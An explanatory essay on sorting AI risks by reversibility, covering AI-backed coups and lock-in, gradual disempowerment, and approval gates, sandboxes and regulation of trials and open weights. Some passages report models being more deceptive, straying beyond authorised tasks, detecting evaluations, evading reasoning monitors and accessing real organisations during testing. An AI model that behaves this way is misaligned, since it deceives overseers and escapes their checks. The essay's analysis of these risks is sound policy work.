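People can often reverse an ordinary coup. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because military units refused to attack the Russian parliament. A coup would become irreversible once its leaders had enough automated forces and factories to stay in power without anyone else's cooperation, and no foreign government was strong enough to intervene. Before then, outsiders might notice that one person controlled military AI outside the lawful chain of command, or that a developer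 was refusing to let anyone check its models for hidden loyalties.

People plotting to seize power with AI would need a system that could replace an army and still obey them, which would be very difficult. If nobody knew how to control such a system, they might lose power to it. Their opponents would probably also have capable AI, since several companies are close to the frontier and the best open-weight models follow within months. A plot would be most dangerous if one group suddenly gained a long lead, or if governments bought all their military AI from one supplier.

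### Whether AI-backed rule could last for millions of years

In *AGI and lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work people can, would make possible institutions that could competently pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. People can still change an ordinary law despite barriers such as voting rules and lobbies, but an institution of this kind could permanently block changes to itself.

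Human institutions change partly because each generation understands the founders' wishes differently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that an AI-based institution could store its goals as digital data and keep copies in many places. AI systems would apply the goals to new situations. If later systems began to drift, the institution could restart an earlier version to check their decisions.

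An institution that keeps many copies of its data is very unlikely to lose it. Suppose it keeps 11 copies, each with a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any year, and repairs them every year to match the majority. This would fail only if at least six copies became corrupted in the same year. If the copies fail independently, that would happen about once in two billion years.

A revolt, or a cause that affects every copy, is much more likely to end the institution. With a 0.1% risk of collapse each year, it would have only an even chance of lasting 693 years. An even chance of lasting a million years would require a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million. Nobody could confirm such a low risk from experience, since even the oldest human institutions have lasted only a few thousand years.

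The institution would also need enough power to defeat every challenger, which probably means governing the whole world or having the support of most of its economic and military powers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that this kind of lock-in would be technologically feasible, not that it will happen. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case in *Weak point in “most important century”* and calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

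Perfectly preserved goals may also be less stable than they sound, because a rule written for one world can have several reasonable meanings in another. Judges face this problem when they apply old constitutions to new technology. If it ever became possible to copy the founder's mind, the institution could consult the copy, but the copy might change its opinion when it learned what had happened since. This uncertainty about interpretation is probably the strongest reason to doubt that an AI-backed regime could last millions of years.

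Even a dictatorship that lasted only 200 years would be irreversible for everyone who lived and died under it, and it would need far less reliable technology than a permanent one. An institution's rule would become irreversible once it controlled all the forces that could remove it and nobody, including its own leaders, could change its goals. A government that gave AI systems control over law enforcement and then made their instructions impossible to amend would be approaching that point.

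### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose control of their institutions without an AI rebellion or a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could take over most of these roles, institutions would have less reason to consider what people want, even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

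The process might begin with companies replacing workers to cut costs. The government would then collect less of its tax revenue from wages and more from AI companies, so ministers would give those companies more attention. The companies could use their influence to get rules that favoured further automation. People who objected would have less money to campaign with and could no longer threaten to strike. They might also get most of their news and political advice from AI systems those companies controlled.

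Oil states are a partial parallel to AI-backed rule. A government funded by oil depends less on its citizens' work and taxes, and many such governments are less accountable as a result. But Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they are in place before the money arrives.

In this process, a society can pass the point of no return without noticing. Suppose people lose 5% of their remaining influence every year and need at least half of their original influence to reverse the trend. They would have 51% left after 13 years and 49% after 14. The loss in the fourteenth year would be slightly smaller than in any earlier year, and a government could undo that year's changes taken alone, but people would no longer have enough influence to make it do so. In reality, nobody knows where the threshold is, and different groups would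 reach it at different times.

Competition makes early reversal harder for countries as well as companies, because a country that limits automation may fall behind its neighbours in income and military strength. Each organisation may still be able to reverse its own steps, but reversing the whole trend would require many organisations to act together.

The trend would become irreversible once institutions no longer needed anything that people could withhold and elections no longer changed what governments did. Earlier signs would include a steep fall in the share of tax revenue from wages, important decisions that no official could explain or overrule, and policies that stayed the same whoever won. So far the evidence is weak, since economists still disagree about whether AI has reduced hiring at all.

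Opponents of this argument can reasonably expect people to defend their interests while they still have votes, property and courts, as voters did in the ballots on data centers. People can also use AI to understand proposed laws, organise campaigns and monitor governments, which could increase their influence instead of reducing it.

These defences work best against changes that people can see. Residents notice a data center next to their town, but they may not notice that a ministry now follows an AI's recommendation in 95% of cases, up from 60% five years earlier. Incomes are easier to protect, since a government could tax automated production and pay every citizen a share. But citizens would then rely on payments from a government that no longer needed their work, and they would have to find another way to make sure it kept paying.

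## How to sort AI risks by reversibility

A regulator can judge whether an AI product, release or rule is fit for a trial by asking five questions in order:

1. How soon would someone notice the harm?
2. Could someone stop it?
3. Would it stay within the place that runs the trial?
4. What could people restore afterwards?
5. How large is the worst case?

The question about noticing comes first because an off switch is useless until somebody knows to use it. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 20 applicants a day. If the employer notices after 30 days and takes another day to switch it off, the tool will have wrongly rejected 620 people. Switching it off within an hour of noticing would have spared about 19 of them, while noticing after five days would have spared 500.

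The same is true at AI companies. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Deciding to give the order can take much longer. Under a rule announced in August, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that an alert is false before OpenAI halts the process, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

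The first three answers show whether a trial could work, and the last two show how much is at stake if it doesn't. A tool that designs leaflets can go ahead even if nobody could recall it, because the worst it could do is design a leaflet badly. If the worst case is a catastrophe, a fast off switch is not enough, because the switch might fail.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a similar test to choose which dangers the company tracks most closely. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to bring about with the tools of 2021, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A harm that is immediate but repairable can meet the last condition, so severity mostly determines which risks qualify. The test suits a company looking for its worst dangers, but it doesn't help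 sort smaller risks, such as those from a hiring tool.

### A two-stage model of approval

In the May 2026 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues model the economics of AI trials. A company in the model has built an AI system that may harm its users or everyone else. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, it uses the results to choose between public release and withdrawal.

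Leaving out a term for harm to the company itself, immediate release is best when

u − i ≥ N × e

Here u is the benefit to each user and i is the expected harm to that user. N is the size of the population, and e is the expected harm that one person's use does to each member of it.

Suppose a million people could use a system worth 10 units to each user in each of two periods, after subtracting any harm to that user. There is a 20% chance that the system is harmful to others, in which case each user causes 100 units of harm, spread over the whole population. The expected harm is 20 units per user, twice the benefit, so the regulator should not allow immediate release.

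A trial may still be worthwhile. If 100,000 users are enough to reveal for certain whether the system is harmful, the trial itself loses 1 million units on average. But there is an 80% chance that the system proves harmless, and full release then brings 10 million units. That chance is worth 8 million on average, so the trial is worth 7 million overall.

The best size for a trial depends on how fast it produces information. In the model, a trial with m users gives an answer with probability (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that guarantees an answer and α is below 1, so the first users add the most information. With α = 0.5 and κ = 100,000, the regulator should use all 100,000 users. If guaranteeing an answer instead took 800,000 users, the best trial would have only 200,000, with a 50% chance of an answer.

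### Why taxes on harm fall short

Economists often recommend making companies pay for the harm they cause. In this model, a tax equal to the actual damage works perfectly if the company and the regulator agree about the risk. But suppose the company puts the chance of harm at 5%. It then expects to pay 5 units in tax per user and can charge each user 10, so it releases the system to everyone, even though the regulator expects a loss of 10 units per user.

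The tax can fail even if the company estimates the risk correctly. If the company can't pay more than its sales revenue of 10 units per user, a 20% chance of harm means an expected bill of only 2 units per user.

The regulator could instead charge in advance for its own estimate of the damage, 20 units per user. This would stop immediate release, but an optimistic company would still tend to run too large a trial, because it overestimates the chance that the results will allow a full launch. To correct for that, the regulator would have to know what the company believes, and companies could lower their tax by pretending to be more worried than they are. A limit on the number of users avoids this problem, because any company at least as optimistic as the regulator will want to fill all the places in the trial.

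The argument assumes that the regulator's estimate is right. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the same limit keeps useful products off the market. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well where developers know much more than regulators, the two groups largely agree about the risk, and courts can enforce damages. Their recommendation has also changed since the 2023 version, which found that neither approval nor liability was enough alone and favoured mandatory trials combined with liability when testing was cheap. The reasoning about optimistic companies is more dependable than any ranking of policies.

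### Why spread matters as much as permanence

The two-stage policy works only if the regulator can withdraw the system after the trial. For irreversible releases, Guerreiro and colleagues reduce the model to a single period. The regulator then allows a release only if its expected benefit is at least as large as its expected harm, so it would forbid the system in the example.

That is too strict if the regulator can still protect people outside the trial. In Gans's model, which lets a planner add users later, some irreversible trials are worthwhile. The same is true here if the 100,000 trial users can never give up the system but the other 900,000 don't have to start using it. The table shows the trial's value in millions of units.

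| How the harm arises | Trial users can stop | Trial users can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Each user adds a share of it | +7 | +5.2 |
| Any use at all causes the full harm | −11 | −30.8 |

In the bottom row, a small trial exposes the whole population to the full 100 million units of harm, as might happen if one participant leaked a dangerous model's weights. Spread alone lowers the value of the trial by 18 million, compared with 1.8 million for permanence alone. The gap depends on the numbers, but it will usually be wide when the trial is small, because a small trial limits the damage only if the harm stays in proportion to the trial's size.

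A harm that spreads also reaches people who never agreed to the trial, and it may leave no unaffected group for comparison. If the harm crosses a border, the regulator can't order anyone abroad to repair it. The EU AI Act already includes spread in its definition of systemic risk, which Emergo by UL quotes as covering effects that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain".

The organiser's plan for containing a trial may be wrong, as OpenAI's was before the Hugging Face break-in. eWeek reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which models under evaluation accessed real organisations. A regulator should ask for evidence that the barriers around a trial work, such as the results of an attempt to break through them.

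### When an approval gate is worth its cost

An approval gate is a point that a developer or government may not pass until someone has accepted stated evidence of safety. A gate is worthwhile when

p × s × L > C

where p is the chance of irreversible harm without the gate, s is the share of that harm the gate would prevent, and L is the loss if the harm happens. C is the cost of the gate, including tests, delay and any good products it wrongly stops. Harm that people can repair stays out of L, because trials and compensation can deal with it.

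Suppose publishing a model's weights has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible loss of $10 billion. A review would cost $20 million, mostly from delay, and would halve the expected loss. It would therefore prevent $50 million of loss on average (1% × 50% × $10 billion), which is more than it costs. The review would be worthwhile as long as the chance of harm was above 0.4%.

Gating a harmless release wastes $20 million. Failing to gate a disastrous one saves that $20 million but gives up $5 billion of expected protection, a net loss of $4.98 billion, or 249 times as much. At a 1% risk, gating is the right policy even though 99 of every 100 gates will look unnecessary afterwards.

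Too many gates can also be expensive. Suppose a government requires a $200,000 approval for each of 1,000 hiring tools. If each tool has a 0.1% chance of causing an irreparable $10 million loss, and approval halves that chance, the approvals cost $200 million and avoid an expected $5 million in losses. Small companies would give up first. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recommends reserving more rigorous and costly safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or are intended for high-risk fields, so that a cheap check comes first.

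Safeguards can require substantial computing and delay training, even at a rich company. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, according to eWeek, and in August the company paused its largest planned run of one type of training while it improved its safeguards.

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, conclude that where regulators do require approval, they should be lenient about granting it. But in their model, people keep learning after an activity starts and can withdraw it if enough bad news arrives. This supports lenient approval for hosted products much more than for released weights. Many cases lie between these two. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities that a regulator can undo only at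 a cost, and ask when the regulator should promise not to reopen its decision. With AI, such a promise would be hard to justify unless the remaining harm was clearly smaller than the cost of undoing the approval.

### Nine cases

The table applies the five questions to typical cases. The answers are judgements, and details of a particular product could change them.

| Proposed step | When people would notice harm | Who could stop it | Spread beyond the trial | Hardest loss to restore | Treatment |
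|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool at one employer | Weeks, with good records | The employer, in a day | Little | Missed jobs | Trial |
| AI tutor in half of a school's classes | One term | The school, in a day | Little | A term's learning | Trial |
| Medical aid that advises doctors | Days to months | The hospital, in a day | Little | A few lives | Laboratory tests, then a small trial |
| Medical agent that changes prescriptions itself | Perhaps after an injury | The hospital, but only for later orders | Little | More lives, faster | Gate |
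| Hosted frontier model | Hours to months | The host, in minutes, if it stays contained | Possible | Effects of misuse | Staged release; gate if critical abilities are possible |
| Open weights no more capable or easier to misuse than existing ones | Slowly | Nobody | Worldwide | Little that is new | Quick check, then release |
| Open weights with new biological ability | Perhaps during an outbreak | Nobody | Worldwide | Possibly millions of lives | Gate |
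| One state's AI rule with an expiry date | A year or two | The state's legislature | Some, through companies | Cost of complying | Trial |
| Permanent override of all state AI rules | Years, with no states to compare | Congress | Nationwide | Protection lost meanwhile | Gate: results from states first |

The worst case for an AI tutor that marks fractions is mild. If the same tutor also talks to lonely pupils at night, the worst case may include a suicide, so the school should test how it handles such conversations before any pupil uses it.

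One reason to classify steps instead of technologies is that the same technology can belong on both sides, depending on what people are about to do with it. The two medical systems in the table might run on the same model, but in one of them a doctor can reject bad advice before it reaches the patient. A biology model might be safe enough for a trial on isolated computers with a few vetted scientists but still need a gate before anyone publishes its weights.

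OpenAI now treats research, internal use and public release as separate steps with different protections, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk*. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. That makes sense if a model could escape or be stolen during training, because a review just before launch would come too late.

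### An unknown line and steps that add up

Nobody knows the exact point at which a model becomes dangerous, so a gate may be in the wrong place. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gave the first warning about GPT-6 Astra on 7 August, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the danger only on 1 September. A gate that closed only once the danger was confirmed would have been open for those 25 days.

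A gate should therefore apply as soon as a developer can't rule out the dangerous ability. It also needs a safety margin. If a model's score on a dangerous-skills test can rise 10 points between tests, and 80 is the danger level, protections should start at 70. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly applies safeguards before its models reach critical thresholds.

A margin doesn't help with dangers that nobody has thought to measure. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's test covers only named, measurable threats. When the worst case is very large, the lack of a test should count in favour of a gate. But someone should still have to explain how the harm could happen, because otherwise a regulator could block anything by imagining a disaster.

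Anyone who wants a gate should name the loss, explain why nobody could restore it within the period that matters, and estimate its size. This limits the objection that every act is irreversible in some sense. Without these requirements, established companies could call a rival's product irreversible just to delay it.

A more serious objection is that steps each correctly sorted as trials can still do lasting harm together, like the benefits systems in a hundred towns. Suppose each town's trial has a 0.1% chance of contributing an irreparable $100 million loss. A gate that halved this risk would save an average of $50,000 per town, so a $200,000 gate would not be worthwhile for any of them. Across all 100 towns, though, the expected preventable loss is $5 million, so an equally effective joint review would be well worth its $1 million cost. The regulator should repeat the five questions for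 the whole group at set points, such as when a tenth and then a third of towns have adopted the system, while other towns still know how to work without it.

### The case for resilience over restricting access

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that restricting access to AI models is the right approach. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that governments should focus on resilience, meaning society's capacity to deal with harm wherever it comes from. Against AI-written scam emails, for example, they would strengthen spam filters and browsers, because a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or fraud. They also want early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better funding for research on risks, all of which would help even if their view of AI is wrong.

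Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions can make society more fragile. If only a few companies may build powerful models, many products will share the same flaws, and fewer outside researchers will be able to study them. A single leak could then defeat the main defence. In a 2026 essay, they add that restrictions would gain a few months at most, because open-weight models are so close behind the best closed ones.

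Their points about delay and resilience fit into the gating rule. If an equivalent model will appear within months, the gate in the weights example might prevent only 5% of the loss instead of half. It would then save $5 million on average, less than its $20 million cost. Better defences would have the same effect if they cut the possible loss from $10 billion to $1 billion. But each gate would prevent much more of the loss if every developer of such a model faced the same one, though Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this would take unprecedented international coordination.

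They also reject the use of probabilities for AI risk. Insurers can estimate car accidents from past ones, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes and no precise model of how they would happen, so expert estimates vary by orders of magnitude. This is a weakness in the rule. If the chance of harm in the weights example could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%, the gate saves between $0.5 million and $500 million on average, so we can't calculate whether it is worth its cost. The rule still narrows the disagreement to whether the chance is above 0.4%. In other cases, the gate is so cheap, or the possible loss so large, that every serious estimate leads to the same decision.

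Narayanan and Kapoor also object on moral grounds that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That is a good reason to demand strong arguments for a gate. But the people exposed to an irreversible release haven't agreed to the risk either, and they can't opt out later if the optimists are wrong.

The disagreement over policy is narrower than it appears. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and that tests before release, if governments organised them well, could give defenders time. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects their view of AI but suggests their policy conclusions may be correct, because defenders must keep up with attackers. A legal review in Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

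Resilience works best against frequent attacks that do limited damage, since defenders can learn from each one. It is less able to replace checks before release when one successful attack could kill millions. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening orders, as Toner does, and tracking access to dangerous materials. But they concede that the US government has done little to build resilience. Until those defences exist, a regulator deciding whether to allow a release has to assume the larger loss.

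## Sandboxes for reversible risks and approval gates for irreversible steps

Utah lets software renew some patients' prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. It does this in a sandbox, a limited trial that a regulator supervises, often with some rules relaxed. Sandboxes suit products that a regulator can stop and whose mistakes can mostly be repaired. Irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights of a model with new biological abilities, need an approval gate.

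### A sandbox from application to exit

Utah's prescription pilot, which uses software from Doctronic, began in January 2026. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) calls it the first in the country to let AI renew prescriptions autonomously. The pilot covers 30-, 60- or 90-day supplies of drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure.

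Doctronic first needed an agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry. Such agreements can cover restitution to users, civil fines and the time a company gets to correct a breach, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. Government Technology reports that during the pilot, the state is tracking how quickly patients get refills, whether they take their medicine, patient satisfaction, and the effects on safety and cost.

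Politico reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drugs before the software acted alone. Even 250 correct renewals would be consistent with an error rate of about 1.2% (3 divided by 250). The harm from each mistake also depends on the size of the supply. If the software misses a dangerous interaction with a new drug, a patient with a 90-day supply may take the combination for three months before the next renewal. Starting with 30-day supplies would cut that to one month.

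On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. The state replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). In May, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the board. A stopping rule in the sandbox agreement should settle this kind of dispute in advance.

### Four schemes compared

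| Scheme | What a company gets | Protection for others | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Guidance, and no fines under the Act if it follows the agreed plan in good faith | The company stays liable for damage; authorities can suspend the trial | Countries have until August 2027 to open a sandbox |
| Utah | A rule adjusted for one product | Terms on restitution and fines | In use since 2024 |
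| UK AI Growth Lab | A temporary exemption from some rules | Rules that no exemption may touch; existing rights to compensation | Advice only; exemptions expected from 2027 |
| US SANDBOX Act | A federal waiver for up to two years, renewable to a total of ten | Public notice; reports of harm within 72 hours | A bill |

The EU gives companies the least freedom of the four. Under *Chapter VI* of the EU AI Act, a company and a national authority first agree on a plan that sets out the trial's aims, methods and timetable. If the trial reveals a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that nobody can reduce effectively, the authority can suspend it temporarily or permanently. At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which should help the company's product pass the Act's checks faster. The public sees this report only if the company and the authority both agree, so another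 company could unknowingly repeat a failed trial. But authorities must publish at least a summary of their yearly reports on incidents and lessons.

Few of these sandboxes exist so far. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, cites an August 2025 count in which only Spain's was operating and 16 countries had announced no plans. Spain began with 12 high-risk systems and that December published guidance based on the experience. EU countries had until August 2026 to open a sandbox, but the amendment that delayed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties gave them another year, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Marcelin warns that companies may choose the country with the most lenient supervision. The Act's *Article 58* requires common rules on who may take part, which should make this harder.

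*AI Growth Lab* (2025), a proposal from the British government's technology department (DSIT), goes further. It gives the example of software that reads medical scans. British law requires a registered professional to take responsibility for each reading, so AI can only assist. In the Lab, a company could get a time-limited licence to let its software work alone, and officials could end the pilot at any time. Legislation would list "red lines", rules that no exemption could override, probably including consumer protection, safety and workers' rights. If a pilot succeeded, ministers could make the change permanent with parliamentary approval.

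For now, the Lab can't relax any rules. The version that opened in June 2026, starting with legal services, helps companies understand existing rules, and the Legal Services Board confirms that the Lab requires no rule changes. HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) promises wider sandbox powers, ready for use in 2027, through a Regulating for Growth Bill.

The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for waivers of federal rules. The White House science office would coordinate the decisions, according to Akin Gump's *Chair Cruz Introduces “Sandbox” Bill/AI Framework* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules* reports that applicants would have to describe the foreseeable risks and how they would reduce them. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*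 (Kraus, 2026) describes the bill as part of a broader movement to remove constraints on AI. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

Ten years is too long for a trial because customers may by then depend on the product so heavily that no regulator would dare to end the waiver. The waiver would then become permanent without anyone having shown that it worked. A two-year limit would be safer if renewal required published results.

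### What evaluations have measured

The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance, where Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first in 2016. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, by Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, uses differences in when companies entered to estimate the effect of taking part. Companies raised about 15% more money after entering, and their chance of raising capital at all rose by half. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

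DSIT expects a much larger effect, with companies in the Growth Lab attracting 6.6 times as much investment as they would without it. The 15% estimate is more believable, because regulators choose promising applicants, so comparing companies inside and outside a sandbox can easily exaggerate its benefit. If strong companies raise £6.6 million each and weak ones £1 million, a sandbox that admits only the strong ones will show a 6.6-fold difference even if it does nothing for them.

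DSIT also reports that the financial regulator's innovation programme brought products to market 40% faster than standard authorisation. All of these figures measure benefits to companies, and faster approval is good for customers only if the regulator still catches bad products. The figures don't show whether customers lost money less often, got better products or received compensation when a trial went wrong.

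There is even less evidence on AI sandboxes. Spain's guidance shows that its officials learned something, but not whether the 12 systems became safer. The Utah Code requires the state's AI office to report the findings and outcomes of its trials to legislators before 30 November each year. For the prescription pilot, the most useful result would be a comparison with similar patients who renewed through a clinic. Without one, legislators couldn't tell whether 12 hospital admissions among the pilot's patients was a high or low number.

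Sandboxes also take up regulators' time. Marcelin cites a World Bank warning that administrative burdens and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits. A regulator with ten experts can supervise only a few trials closely, and a badly supervised trial gives a product an official endorsement it hasn't earned.

### Developers' own gates

Most approval gates for advanced AI are commitments that companies have set for themselves. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes them as if-then commitments, which became common after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. If tests show that a model exceeds a defined level of ability, the developer must add specified safeguards, restrict access or keep the model private. Nearly all of these policies cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zhang notes that the policies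 remain largely untested and may not hold under pressure.

On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

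OpenAI kept to this gate at a commercial cost, and it says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. But the delay was short, because the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Holding back a model for a year while competitors took its customers would be a much harder test. Only OpenAI decided whether the model passed, and it could have decided differently.

The successor also shows why passing a gate may not be enough. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. But these results are less reassuring because its system card, quoted by Mowshowitz, reports more signs that it detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

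GPT-6.1 Astra would have been a hosted model. Approval gates matter even more for open weights, but they have a weaker record there. Zhang reports that before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Other open models did about as well, which limited the added risk from releasing it.

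Many developers now release models in stages. For example, before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026, it let selected security companies test the model, then offered a hosted version. Defenders got some time to prepare, but the released model could still build complete cyberattacks without human help.

### A framework for releasing open weights

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI published a framework that helps developers decide when to withhold model weights. In it, Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones.

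| Zone | Decision |
|---|---|
| Green | Publish the weights, with documentation and some monitoring afterwards |
| Yellow | Release in stages, or limit access to approved users |
| Red | Suspend the release and reassess the model |

A model enters the red zone when it crosses a "red line", an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable, such as giving serious help with a biological attack. The developer must then withhold the weights because it could not undo their release. If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, the only remaining options are to strengthen society's defences and get websites and other companies to help contain it.

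To choose a zone, the developer considers what the model can do, who might misuse it, where people will use it, and how well society could withstand the harm. The developer has to assess the most dangerous version that a skilled team could make from the weights, rather than the version with its own safeguards in place. Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

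Suppose a developer is willing to host models that score up to 80 on a test of dangerous skills. It might publish the weights only of models that score up to 60, because outsiders could add 15 points by retraining a model and the test could be off by five. These numbers are invented, and the framework doesn't supply real ones. It relies on an overall judgement, so two developers could put the same model in different zones, and a developer that badly wanted to publish could probably justify doing so.

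Another questionable choice in the framework is to leave loss of control out of its discussion of the added risks of openness, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this danger worse. People would have a better chance of stopping a dangerous AI that ran only on its developer's computers than one that thousands of strangers could run. Because the framework is designed for mistakes that nobody can correct, lack of evidence is a weak reason to leave out a risk.

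Still, Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, has now publicly endorsed the principle that some weights should stay private. The first real test will come when Z.ai has a model that is clearly in the red zone and a competitor is about to publish a similar one.

### Testing before release in the United States

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's October analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models that month, and OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After this, companies may not feel free to ignore a voluntary process.

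This arrangement can stop a dangerous release, including a release of weights if the developer cooperates. But developers should also know what evidence they need to pass the gate, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to share information about the framework. Outsiders can't check whether officials apply the same standard to every company, or whether they object to a model because it is dangerous or because its maker has annoyed them. Thirty days may also be too short to find abilities that appear only after others retrain the model.

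Three proposals in Congress would put government gates into law. Transformer's December article *The strongest AI bills yet* reports that each would provide for evaluations and set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
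- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Their main provisions suggest how each would deal with three irreversible steps.

| Step | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
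|---|---|---|---|
| A US company publishes dangerous weights | Caught only if the regulator acts in time | Caught, if tests reveal the danger | Probably caught, once the law applies |
| A model escapes during a company's internal use | Probably missed | Probably missed | Possibly caught by evaluators on site |
| A foreign company publishes dangerous weights | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The MONITOR Act best suits the release of weights because the developer can't release them until the regulator agrees. A regulator that only has the power to block a model must notice the danger and act before the first download. The FRONTIER Act would make this harder because the regulator would have no binding standard to cite when a company disputed its decision.

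The SAFE AI Act would cover earlier dangers, but most of its measures wouldn't apply until 18 months after it passed. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by about four months. If a closed model gained a dangerous ability on the day the Act passed, an open model might have it about 14 months before most of the Act applied. The Act's liability rule would give companies a reason to be careful, but paying damages can't recall released weights, and damages in the billions could bankrupt the company.

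### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU relies on developers to carry out safety duties themselves. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computer operations. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the weights. They have covered new models since August 2025, and Future of Privacy Forum (2026) notes that older models have until August 2027 to comply.

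Under the European Commission's voluntary code, a developer goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market, but it doesn't need the office's approval. The Commission can later demand that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and since August 2026 it can also impose fines. A developer can comply with such a demand for a hosted model but not for published weights, though it could still be fined. For published weights, the EU can therefore intervene most effectively before release, when its formal powers are weakest.

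The fines may still deter a careless release. Developers have more reason to test properly if they know they will have to explain their tests to a regulator and could lose access to the large European market.

### What a gate can miss

Even a strict approval gate depends on tests that may miss the danger. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Suppose 20 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and tests catch 80% of those with no false alarms. Then 984 models pass, and four of them, or one in 246, are dangerous. If the models learn to recognise tests and the detection rate falls to 50%, one in 99 of the models that pass is dangerous.

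Better tests can reduce this risk. Zhang proposes that evaluators state in advance the skills, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time they assume an attacker has. A model that gives no useful help to a novice in a week might still help a well-funded team over a year, and a developer that tests only the first case shouldn't claim to have ruled out the second. Anthropic said in February 2026 that clearly ruling out the next level of danger might soon be difficult or impossible. Where that is true, the safer rule is to refuse permission for an open-weight release until the evidence improves, though closer monitoring may be enough for a hosted model.

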